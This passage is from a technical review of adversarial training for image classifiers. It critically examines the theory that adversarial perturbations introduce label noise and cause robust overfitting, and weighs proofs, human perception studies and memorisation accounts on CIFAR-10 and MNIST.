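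p_e(D) is the share of examples whose assigned label differs from the true one, Ỹ is the assigned label, Y is the true label, and δ is the chance that the statement fails, not a perturbation. The square-root term accounts for chance in which examples are drawn. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05 it is 0.006, so in the symmetric example at least 9.4% of the labels, or 4,700, are wrong.

This step is sound. The distance is only a lower bound on the noise, since two identical fifty-fifty distributions are at distance 0 even though independent draws from them disagree half the time. But the example assumes its value of η, so we still need a reason to think that an attack changes the true probabilities, and an estimate of how much.

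### How far an attack could shift the probabilities

Lemma 4.1 is meant to supply that reason. Write q for P(Y = y|x), the true probability of the clean image's label, and x′ for the perturbed image. The lemma states that

$$\lVert P(Y|x')-P(Y|x)\rVert_{TV}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M .$$

L is the probability's Lipschitz constant, its steepest possible slope. The Hessian is the table of the probability's second derivatives, which describe how its slope changes in each direction. The Hessian's smallest and largest eigenvalues, σ_m and σ_M, are the least and greatest curvature in any direction.

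In the proof, an attacker who knows the true probabilities moves the image a distance ε in the direction that lowers q fastest. If the initial slope is g, the probability falls by at least εg − ε²σ_M/2, where the second term allows for the slope flattening along the way. Half of this fall counts towards the total variation distance.

The last step is to show that the slope is steep enough. The proof takes a point x\* where the class is certain, so the probability is 1 and the slope is 0. The probability drops from 1 to q between x\* and x, at a rate of at most L, so the points are at least (1 − q)/L apart. If the slope grows by at least σ_m per unit of distance, it is at least σ_m(1 − q)/L at x. Substituting this value for g gives the lemma.

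Theorem 4.3 combines the two lemmas. Let D′ be the set of perturbed images with their inherited labels. Since the clean labels are right, the inherited ones follow the clean image's true probabilities, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p_e(D')\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-\mathbb{E}_x\,q)}{2L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma_M}{4}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The theorem guarantees more label noise when a researcher uses a larger perturbation budget or a dataset with more ambiguous images, as long as the ε² term stays small.

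### When the clean label is certain

If the clean image certainly shows a dog, q = 1 and the factor 1 − q is zero. Only negative terms remain, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The symmetric example starts from such an image, so Lemma 4.1 can't justify the example's assumed shift of 0.1. The example still illustrates how a shift would produce wrong labels.

Even for less certain images, the guarantee is small. The slope is at most L in either direction, so if it changes by at least σ_m per unit of distance across a ball of radius ε, then σ_m is at most L/ε. The first term of the lemma is then at most (1 − q)/2. For an image that is a dog with probability q = 0.99, the lemma can guarantee at most 0.5% label noise. For a guarantee of 10%, the clean image must be at most 80% likely to be a dog. The proof could have counted the whole fall in probability instead of half, because "dog" alone is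 one of the groups of classes that the distance covers. That would double the guarantee, to 1% for the image with q = 0.99.

Dong and colleagues reasonably treat the factor 1 − q as a prediction that ambiguous images have more noise. But the early version also assumes that most images in the original dataset are close to certain, and the guarantee is weakest for those images. The lower bound on their noise is near zero, so the actual noise could be small or large.

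### The curvature assumption

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the network probabilities used in their relabelling method may be inaccurate and that training a second network takes more computation. They do not list the curvature assumption as a limitation, but it has a problem that follows from the terms of the lemma.

A probability can't exceed 1, so it is at its maximum at x\*, where the class is certain. At a maximum, the surface curves downwards or is flat, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative or zero. The lemma requires every eigenvalue to be positive, which means the surface curves upwards like a bowl. If the bowl included x\*, where the slope is zero, x\* would be its lowest point and the probability would be greater than 1 all around it, which is impossible. If the bowl covers only the area around x, the proof's assumption that the slope grows steadily between x and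 x\* is no longer justified.

One repair is to assume that the probability curves downwards in every direction. The slope then still grows with distance from the peak, and it gets steeper during the attack instead of flattening out, so the negative ε² term disappears. The probability would fall a little even if the attack started from an image whose label was certain, because every direction leads down from the peak.

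The repaired version still needs some curvature in all 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. A single flat direction makes σ_m zero and removes the guarantee, and many changes, such as a faint tint in one corner of the background, presumably have no effect on whether the picture shows a dog. The early version of the paper also relies on flat directions. It argues that random Gaussian noise leaves the true probabilities unchanged because images occupy only a few of the available dimensions and the noise is almost always at right angles to them. It assumes that both the slope and the curvature are zero in the directions of the noise.

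A textbook model shows that the conclusion can hold even where the lemma doesn't apply. Suppose dogs and cats form two Gaussian clouds of equal size and shape. The probability of "dog" is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s rises along one direction and stays constant in the other 3,071. Wherever "dog" is the more probable class, the curve bends downwards along that one direction and the curvature is never positive, so the lemma doesn't apply. An attack still changes the label probabilities. Lowering s from 4.6 to 2.2 cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.99 to 0.90. The same reduction in s starting from 10 cuts it only from 0.99995 to 0.9995, so the more ambiguous image shifts more. The early version also used Gaussian clouds to check that the slope shrinks in proportion to 1 − q as the class becomes certain, and in this model it does.

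### How far apart the classes lie

If perturbing a photograph of a dog could produce a real photograph of a cat, the label "dog" would clearly be wrong. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close photographs of different classes are to each other. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L∞ distance.

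| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The training-to-training figure for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, excludes three of the 73,257 training images. These involved a duplicate with more than one label and a very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

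In CIFAR-10, the two closest images from different classes are 54 colour steps apart, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8. Even if an attacker moved each image towards the other by the full budget, the gap would shrink by only 16 steps.

Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation of size r. It assigns an image to whichever class has the nearest member. Perturbing a CIFAR-10 training image of a dog by 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.181 from every other class. So a classifier can give every perturbed training image the label of the original image without contradicting any other label in the dataset. Yang and colleagues also cite other researchers' estimates that the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on standard datasets is zero for typical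 perturbation sizes.

These are distances between samples, and Yang and colleagues caution that the full distributions may come closer together, though any closer pairs must be too rare to appear in the test sets. The L∞ distance also depends only on the colour value that differs most, so two nearly identical pictures would count as far apart if they differed sharply at one pixel. Classes are less well separated in other kinds of data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied a related algorithm to thirteen datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar inputs but different labels. Separating the classes in one of those five required removing about a third of the examples.

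The early version of the label-noise paper cites the CIFAR-10 measurement to rule out ordinary mislabelling, in which the perturbation turns a dog into a cat. Dong and colleagues agree that "dog" remains the most probable class and claim only that it becomes less probable. This claim is compatible with the measured distances, which don't determine any probabilities in the space between photographs. The photographs would be the same whether the probability of "dog" stayed at 1 throughout the perturbation budget or fell to 0.9 at its edge.

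The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a similar gap. A Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input, has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole space of possible inputs. Otherwise, it can be right about every input that occurs in the data and wrong about perturbed inputs that fall outside. The data distribution does not define P(Y|x) there, so someone has to choose a standard for the correct label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) measures robustness against a base classifier, which could be a human. It proves that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if this base classifier is a Bayes classifier.

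If people set the standard, as the early version's definition implies, the first premise is a claim about human judgement, which experiments can test. But the early version supports this premise partly by noting that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Transfer shows that networks respond in similar ways, which could happen because they pack their features alike, even if no expert changed their mind about the picture.

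### From the true probabilities to a real network

Lemma 4.1 also assumes the attacker works on the true probabilities, whereas in adversarial training, PGD attacks the current network. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) points out that even the most accurate possible classifier may be vulnerable, so attacking the true probabilities is a meaningful idea. But an attack on a network can exploit a fault unrelated to the true class. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples fooled one network and left the others almost unaffected, so there is little reason to think they changed the true probability of "dog".

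Dong and colleagues address this with Lemma 4.4, which limits how far a trained network's probabilities can be from the true ones. If the two are close, lowering the network's probability for "dog" must lower the true one too. Using this lemma, Theorem 4.5 states that with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

$$p_e(D')\ \ge\ \varepsilon\left[\big(1-\mathbb{E}_x f_\theta(x)_y\big)\frac{\sigma_m}{2L_\theta}-2\rho\left(\Big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\Big)L_\theta+L\right)\right]-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\Big(1+\sqrt{4\kappa\,\mathcal N K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac2\delta} .$$

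Here f_θ(x)_y is the probability the network gives the assigned label, and L_θ is the network's Lipschitz constant. The covering number 𝒩 is the number of balls of radius ρε needed to cover the images, and κ is another constant.

The balls are needed because each training image has one label, "dog" or "cat", and never "90% dog". A network can learn the figure of 90% only from many similar images, some with one label and some with the other. The proof therefore groups nearby images and compares averages within each group. The first error term in Lemma 4.4 is

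$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\mathcal N K}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}} .$$

If every training image needs its own ball, 𝒩 equals N and the two cancel. With K = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the term is the square root of 5 × 3.69, or about 4.3. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the lemma then puts no limit on the error in the network's probabilities. Theorem 4.5 uses the comparison for both the clean and the perturbed image, which doubles the term to 8.6. Collecting more images doesn't help if each new image also needs a new ball. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is trivial when a ball contains only one image.

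The doubled term falls below 1 only if at most 677 balls cover CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an average of at least 74 images per ball. Larger balls would hold more images, but the theorem subtracts a penalty that grows with their radius.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that small balls in CIFAR-10 contain no direct evidence of the uncertainty that the theorem needs. Two images in a ball with an L∞ radius of 8/255 are at most 16/255 apart, and CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so all the images in such a ball have the same label. Most of these balls probably hold a single photograph, because Paleka and Sanyal found that images of the same class are not much closer together than images of different classes. Even if a ball held many images, they would all be of one class, such as dogs, and a network that matched their labels would give "dog"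 a probability of 1. The factor 1 − f_θ(x)_y would then be zero, and the guarantee would disappear again.

### Too certain, but not the wrong class

In the symmetric example, the inherited label "dog" is still the best single answer. The perturbed image is a dog with probability 0.9, and no other class has a probability above about 0.011. A classifier that always answers "dog" therefore has the highest possible accuracy on such images. However, the label leaves out the 10% probability that the image belongs to another class.

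This differs from the noise in Nakkiran's black and white squares, which a network could fit only by making exceptions for individual images. In the symmetric example, every copy of the perturbed dog has the label "dog", so the network only has to become more confident to fit the labels. The results about fitting annotators' mistakes therefore don't necessarily apply here. The early version argues that mismatched probabilities are a special case of label noise and should affect training in the same way, but the overfitting experiments are needed to test whether they do.

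The best defence of the account is that overconfidence does harm even when it leaves the network's answer unchanged. Suppose the true probabilities are those of the symmetric example. When labels are drawn from that distribution, a network that reproduces it exactly has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.54. A network that gives "dog" 0.999 and shares the rest equally has an average loss of 0.91, although both networks always answer "dog". Training on the inherited label alone favours the second network, whose loss on that label is 0.001, compared with 0.105 for the first. A soft label, which spreads some probability over other classes, would favour the first network.

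This argument assumes only that the class of some perturbed images is less certain than their labels imply, and does not depend on Lemma 4.1 or a covering number. It would also apply to an ambiguous clean photograph. *Soften to Defend Towards Adversarial Robustness via Self Guided Label Refinement* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this argument, adopting the mismatch explanation and refining the labels during training.

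An improvement from softer labels doesn't prove that the old labels were wrong. *NoiLin* reports that deliberately adding random wrong labels during adversarial training reduces robust overfitting. If the wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes and change at every pass through the data, they act on average like a soft label. At a rate of 10%, they would match the true probabilities in the symmetric example. The improvement could therefore come from labels that are closer to the truth or from a less confident network. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to use images whose true probabilities are known, and compare labels that match those probabilities with labels that are equally soft but spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes.

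## Do people see the class change?

If human judgement sets the true label, researchers can test the label-noise account by asking people what attacked photographs show. If the share answering "dog" falls from 100% to 95%, the label inherited from the original photograph gives "dog" slightly too much probability. If most people now answer "cat", the inherited label is wrong.

### Small biases from ordinary networks

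In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns. Each person chose between two classes, such as dog and cat. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, with an L∞ limit of 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it no longer lined up with the picture.

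People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with identical participant numbers, and puts the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed's team also ran trials in which neither answer was right, such as making people call an aeroplane either a dog or a cat after an attack had pushed it towards "dog". People chose the attacker's class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than degrade the picture.

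A mistake made after a 70-millisecond glimpse is weak evidence of the true label. Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled their participants without changing the class, because people with unlimited time generally still name the original animal. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by showing 50 people images of cats and dogs with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on controls. Perturbations that hid important details may explain some of the difference, and most people still saw the original animal.

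They then reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. In one experiment, 389 people compared two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. For example, they might see an omelette perturbed towards "cat" beside the same omelette perturbed towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people picked the version perturbed towards the class in the question 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time. Across all four budgets, the average human bias was 5 to 7 percentage points.

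This shows that people respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks, which fits the feature account. A forced choice between two pictures shows which one looks slightly more cat-like, but it can't be converted into P(Y|x), so the result doesn't mean that anyone gave the omelette a 52% chance of being a cat. When participants had to name what a single image showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

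The results also depend on which answers people can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

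### Attacks on robust networks

These perturbations came mainly from ordinarily trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared them with perturbations from adversarially trained networks and found very different results. They showed 119 people recruited online each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and insect. The images had 150,528 values each, and the researchers concentrated on L2 budgets of up to 30, a range in which random changes don't alter the category people see. A perturbation of length 30, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

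At this budget, perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers. When the perturbations were made with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original class. When these perturbations targeted a specific class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same budget did not have this effect. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste probably doesn't fully explain the results.

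The feature account offers a natural explanation for the difference. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by changing fragile patterns without altering the dog's muzzle or ears. A robust network makes little use of those patterns, so the attacker has to change something that people also use to recognise a dog.

How often people choose the attacker's class also depends on the perturbation budget. For the network trained with a budget of 3, that class first received more than 10% of human answers at a budget of about 9. For a network trained with a budget of 10, it did so at about 11. The dramatic changes at a budget of 30 are therefore little evidence of how people would classify these networks' training images, whose perturbations were three to ten times smaller.

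### CIFAR-10 images that lose their class

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255. Their best network, trained adversarially on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The attack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence. The human raters worked at their own pace and afterwards classified the clean versions too.

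The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280 images (2.8% of the test set), the majority label changed because most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The remaining invalid images, about 4.4% of the test set, no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

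If nobody can classify the invalid images except by luck, robust accuracy against this attack can't go much above 93%. Bartoldson and colleagues put the limit lower, at about 90%, based on average human accuracy. They calculate an average of 90.46% for the whole test set by assuming that people would have correctly classified all 7,371 images the network got right. Their formulas for how robustness improves with larger networks and more data also level off near 90%. When they removed the invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

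The attack did not cause all of the raters' errors. Their accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was about 25% lower than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, the attack caused about 660 extra errors, or 6.6% of the test set, and the raters would have misread nearly 300 of the images anyway. The 6.6% is a rough human estimate of how often the inherited label is wrong for this network and attack. It is smaller than the 10% in the symmetric example, and the label errors are concentrated in a minority of images instead of being spread over all of them.

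Three raters from one research team are too few for a precise figure. The ceiling also depends on which network the attacker targets, because an attack on an ordinary network at the same budget can succeed on almost every image without changing what people see. Even so, the study weakens the argument from the distances between photographs. The closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 54 colour steps apart, yet a change of 8 steps made some pictures look like another class, even though they were still far from any real photograph of that class.

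These were test images, attacked more strongly than images usually are in training. The researchers' one example of a training attack is a picture labelled "horse" that looked like either a horse or a dog after ten steps of PGD. The label-noise account describes this situation, but one picture can't show how common it is.

### Attacks that stay among possible images

With artificial images, an experimenter can calculate the true label after an attack instead of asking people. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) drew curves on a 60-by-60-pixel grid and trained a ResNet-34 to tell whether a curve crossed itself. A short list of numbers determined each curve's shape. All the images that such lists can produce form the data manifold, the set of images that could occur in the data. For photographs, nobody knows exactly which images belong to this set.

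After training on 66 million curves, the network was 98.75% accurate. A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. The researchers then restricted the attack to the manifold by changing only each curve's parameters, and they recalculated the true label each time. Accuracy never fell below 94.8% across the nine attack sizes they tried. They describe this as a reduction of more than 90% in adversarial errors, although pixel and parameter budgets aren't directly comparable.

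The remaining errors tended to lie closer to the real class boundary than typical images, for example where a curve almost touched itself. Judging from the examples, Kindermans and Staats thought these images looked ambiguous to people too. But the ordinary pixel attack succeeded almost everywhere, including on curves with an obvious crossing. So for a normally trained network, most adversarial examples in this task were plain mistakes, and their inherited labels were still right.

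Adding random noise to the training images made the network more robust to pixel attacks. Its remaining adversarial errors also lay near the true boundary between classes, much as attacks on robust networks produce images that confuse people. Larger attacks along the manifold often changed the true label, and the network's prediction usually changed to match. Those images would be mislabeled if they kept their old labels in training.

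### When the class changes but the network's answer does not

A network can also fail by keeping its original prediction when a perturbation within the budget changes the class people see in an image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such images invariance-based adversarial examples.

To make such images from MNIST digits, they found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. One researcher also edited digits by hand. Forty people classified the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The last two columns of the table cover only images for which people changed their answer. The adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 0.3, so the second row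 allows larger changes than it was trained to resist.

| L∞ budget | Class changed, automated | Class changed, by hand | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

Another network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but robust accuracy is measured against the original label, even when people see a different digit.

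The shifted-label claim is clearly true on MNIST when the perturbation budget is large enough, because adversarial training then trains the network to label a visible 5 as a 3. The network can learn this and still do well on ordinary test digits, which include no such in-between images. Tramèr and colleagues infer that MNIST contains "overly robust" features, which predict the dataset's labels even under large perturbations but don't match what people mean by the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well.

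Wrong labels don't explain all of the disagreement. Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did, although changes that small probably alter the class of few digits. Training a network to ignore small changes seems to make it ignore some larger ones too. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training set improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets still agreed less than the ordinary one did.

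A better choice of budget can't fully solve the problem. A full solution would need a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. With such a measure, giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would classify every image correctly, so finding the measure is as hard as the original task.

### When the label is a judgement of value

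Copying a label from a nearby example is riskier when the label is a rating of how good an action or situation is. Changing one digit of the dose in a treatment plan barely changes the text, but the new plan may deserve the opposite rating. Copying the old rating is safe only if there is an independent reason to think that no permitted change affects the judgement. People can check this for pictures of dogs by looking, but the consequences of a plan may depend on details that no simple measure of distance captures. An AI system that searches widely for highly rated plans also won't stay within a small distance of the ones people have rated.

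The trainer could ask people to rate each altered plan again, but adversarial training needs a very large number of labels. People's ratings might also have weak points that a search could find, just as attacks on robust networks found weak points in human vision. More time to think helped people who had seen a picture for only 70 milliseconds, but the people who rated the CIFAR-10 images had no time limit and still mistook some of them for another class.

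## Does label noise explain why adversarially trained models get worse with longer training?

Wrong labels can harm a network late in training, as they did to Nakkiran's network with the black and white squares. If adversarial training also gives a network partly wrong labels, its robustness should peak and then decline. Robustness does follow this pattern, and Dong and colleagues argue that label noise is the reason.

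### How robustness declines

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust error of adversarially trained networks after each epoch (one pass through the training data). On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, they reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step) after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

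| Dataset | L∞ budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For ImageNet, they continued training a robust model that other researchers had released. L2 attacks gave the same pattern, though the increase on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

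Longer training rarely makes ordinarily trained networks worse, and it rarely lowers the standard accuracy of adversarially trained ones. When Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially, its robust accuracy fell from 47.35% at its best to 41.42% at the end, while its standard accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked at the test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last, about 10% of the test set. The final network still classified more than 95% of them correctly without an attack, but almost none at the full budget of 8/255. A smaller perturbation than before was enough to fool it. Fitting wrong labels had a similar effect in the MNIST experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, where robust error climbed while standard error stayed low.

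The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved at its best epoch. Rice and colleagues chose the epoch using 1,000 images held out from the training set, and the resulting network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch of the same run. Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or masking out parts of each image, did no better than early stopping when each was used alone and training ran to the end.

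Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a popular alternative to PGD training, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, but this depended on choosing an early epoch. Rice and colleagues got a robust error of 42.3% by stopping ordinary PGD training early, using the same architecture and attack.

### Ordinary training on fixed adversarial examples

Dong and colleagues tested whether perturbed images could cause overfitting even if the perturbations stayed the same throughout training. They drew 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random, attacked each one once with ten steps of PGD against a robust ResNet-18, and kept the original labels. Then they gave a different network, WRN-28-5, 1,000 epochs of standard training on this fixed set. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose markedly, but it did not rise when they left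 the images unperturbed.

This overfitting can't depend on an attacker that keeps adapting to the network, because the experiment didn't have one. But the experiment doesn't show that the labels were wrong. As Nakkiran pointed out, a network trained on dogs perturbed towards "frog" but labelled "dog" can learn to call real frogs dogs. The feature account therefore also predicts that such a training set will cause errors, whether or not people still see a dog, though it doesn't obviously predict that the errors will appear late. Wrong labels were also probably more common here than in normal adversarial training, because the perturbation budget was twice the usual one and the attacked network was robust. Perturbations computed on robust networks are the most likely to change what people see.

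As a control, Dong and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the images instead of attacking them. They made the noise very large, up to 80/255, so that the test error would be about as high as with adversarial images. Training on these noisy images caused no overfitting, so the direction of the distortion must matter, not just its presence.

Dong and colleagues infer that the type of perturbation matters because an attack changes the true label distribution and random noise does not. But an attack, unlike random noise, also adds patterns from another class and pushes an image towards the nearest decision boundary, where it is hardest for a robust network to fit. The random-noise control therefore rules out distortion in general as the cause, but its result fits the feature account and the memorisation of hard images as well as it fits label noise.

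### Larger budgets and cleaner images

Dong and colleagues next varied the perturbation budget in adversarial training itself, again with 5,000 images. They found no overfitting without perturbations, and overfitting became more severe as the budget grew. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report the same trend on CIFAR-10 for budgets between 2/255 and 8/255, with much milder overfitting at 2/255. The label-noise account predicts this trend, but so does an explanation based on hard images, because a larger perturbation also makes an image harder to classify.

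The account also predicts less overfitting when the original images are less ambiguous. To test this, Dong and colleagues scored how clearly each image belongs to its class. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially ten times, kept the most robust version from each run, and averaged the probabilities that these networks gave to the assigned label of the unperturbed image. They then trained new networks on only the highest-scoring images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The higher the scores of the chosen images, the less the networks overfitted.

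The weakness of this experiment is that its score does not separate ambiguous images from unusual ones. A robust network may give "cat" a low probability because the picture could be a cat or a dog, or because it shows an unusual cat that any person would recognise. Choosing high-scoring images removes both kinds. The result is therefore consistent with label noise, but also with unusual, correctly labelled images causing the overfitting. Human ratings of the same images would have distinguished the two explanations.

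### A second fall in error

Dong and colleagues' most distinctive evidence comes from training for far longer than usual. They trained WRN-28-5 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate. Robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, while a small network's error fell throughout.

Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall in test error epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran and other colleagues had described it in ordinary training, where it often appeared only when a considerable share of the labels were wrong. Test error rises when the network starts to fit the wrong labels. CIFAR-10's labels are mostly right, and ordinary training on them showed no such rise. Dong and colleagues therefore took the pattern in adversarial training as a sign that the perturbations had introduced label noise.

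Rice and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Double descent also occurs as networks get larger, and they found it when they adversarially trained networks of increasing width. But networks of every width were clearly worse at the end of training than at their best. Dong and colleagues reply that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon to see the second fall in error.

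The long runs support that reply, with one exception. The second fall also appeared with ResNet-18 and, later in training, with VGG-11. It appeared both when the learning rate followed a smooth curve down to zero and when it rose for 400 epochs and then fell for 600. It did not clearly appear when the learning rate dropped in steps, the usual practice, which Rice and colleagues followed. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very small updates late in training only delay the second fall.

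Even where the second fall occurs, it doesn't identify the cause. Wrong labels often accompany double descent in ordinary training, but any images that a network can fit only by memorising them might have the same effect. The small network's results are equally ambiguous, because a network too small to fit wrong labels is also too small to memorise hard images. The experiment shows more clearly that robust overfitting doesn't require a drop in the learning rate.

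### Memorising hard images

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, a different team (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributed robust overfitting to memorisation. To test whether a network can memorise adversarial examples, they first gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a WRN-28-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD training failed to fit the labels, but TRADES fitted almost all of them, even under attack. TRADES minimises the loss on the unmodified image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for the original and perturbed versions.

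The network was therefore large enough to memorise the random labels, so PGD training failed for another reason. Dong, Xu and colleagues traced the failure to gradients that change abruptly as the weights change. When they began with the loss on unmodified images and gradually switched to the loss on adversarial ones, PGD training fitted the random labels too. When they randomised the labels of only part of the training set, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels.

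In their explanation, some images naturally lie close to the boundary between classes, so a classifier should be less confident about adversarial versions of them. The usual label gives one class a probability of 1, which they call inappropriate or even noisy for such images. They attribute the overfitting to memorising these labels. This is more like a version of the label-noise account than a rival to it, since it also blames labels that are too certain, though only for some images. The random-label experiment shows that networks can memorise wrong labels, but not that ordinary adversarial training contains many, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

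Lee and Chung offer a version of the memorisation account that doesn't need wrong labels. They trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and evaluated each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable. Another 21,899 images were learnable, meaning all 60 networks got them right.

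They then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Networks trained with PGD overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images grew. The objection to the experiment with cleaner images also applies here, since an image that 60 robust networks misclassify may be ambiguous.

Lee and Chung argue that the images are too hard for the network rather than faulty. The same procedure found 8,979 unlearnable images with the small MobileNet-V2 but only 1,559 with the much larger WRN-34-10. If the labels were wrong, they reason, a larger network would have the same trouble with them. But these are training images, and a larger network may get more of them right because it has begun to memorise them.

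### Overfitting when every label is right

Lee and Chung also proved that hard images can cause robust overfitting without any label noise. In their model, an image consists of several patches, one of which contains the signal, while the rest contain random noise. For an image with label y, +1 or −1, the signal patch is

$$x_{\mathrm{signal}}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,y\,u & \text{if the image is learnable,}\\ \alpha\,y\,v & \text{if it is unlearnable.}\end{cases}$$

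Here α is the signal strength, and u and v are orthogonal patterns. The network can detect u but not v. The training attack can change only the signal patch and is too weak to erase the signal, so every label remains correct.

Adversarial training first teaches the network to use u. The loss on learnable images becomes small, so those images stop having much influence on the weights. The unlearnable images still have a high loss, and because the network can't detect v, it can reduce that loss only by memorising the noise in their other patches. An attacker can then add similar noise to a new image and overpower u. The robust test error tends to zero if the training set has no unlearnable images, but is at least about 50% if it has even a few, although the test images are all learnable.

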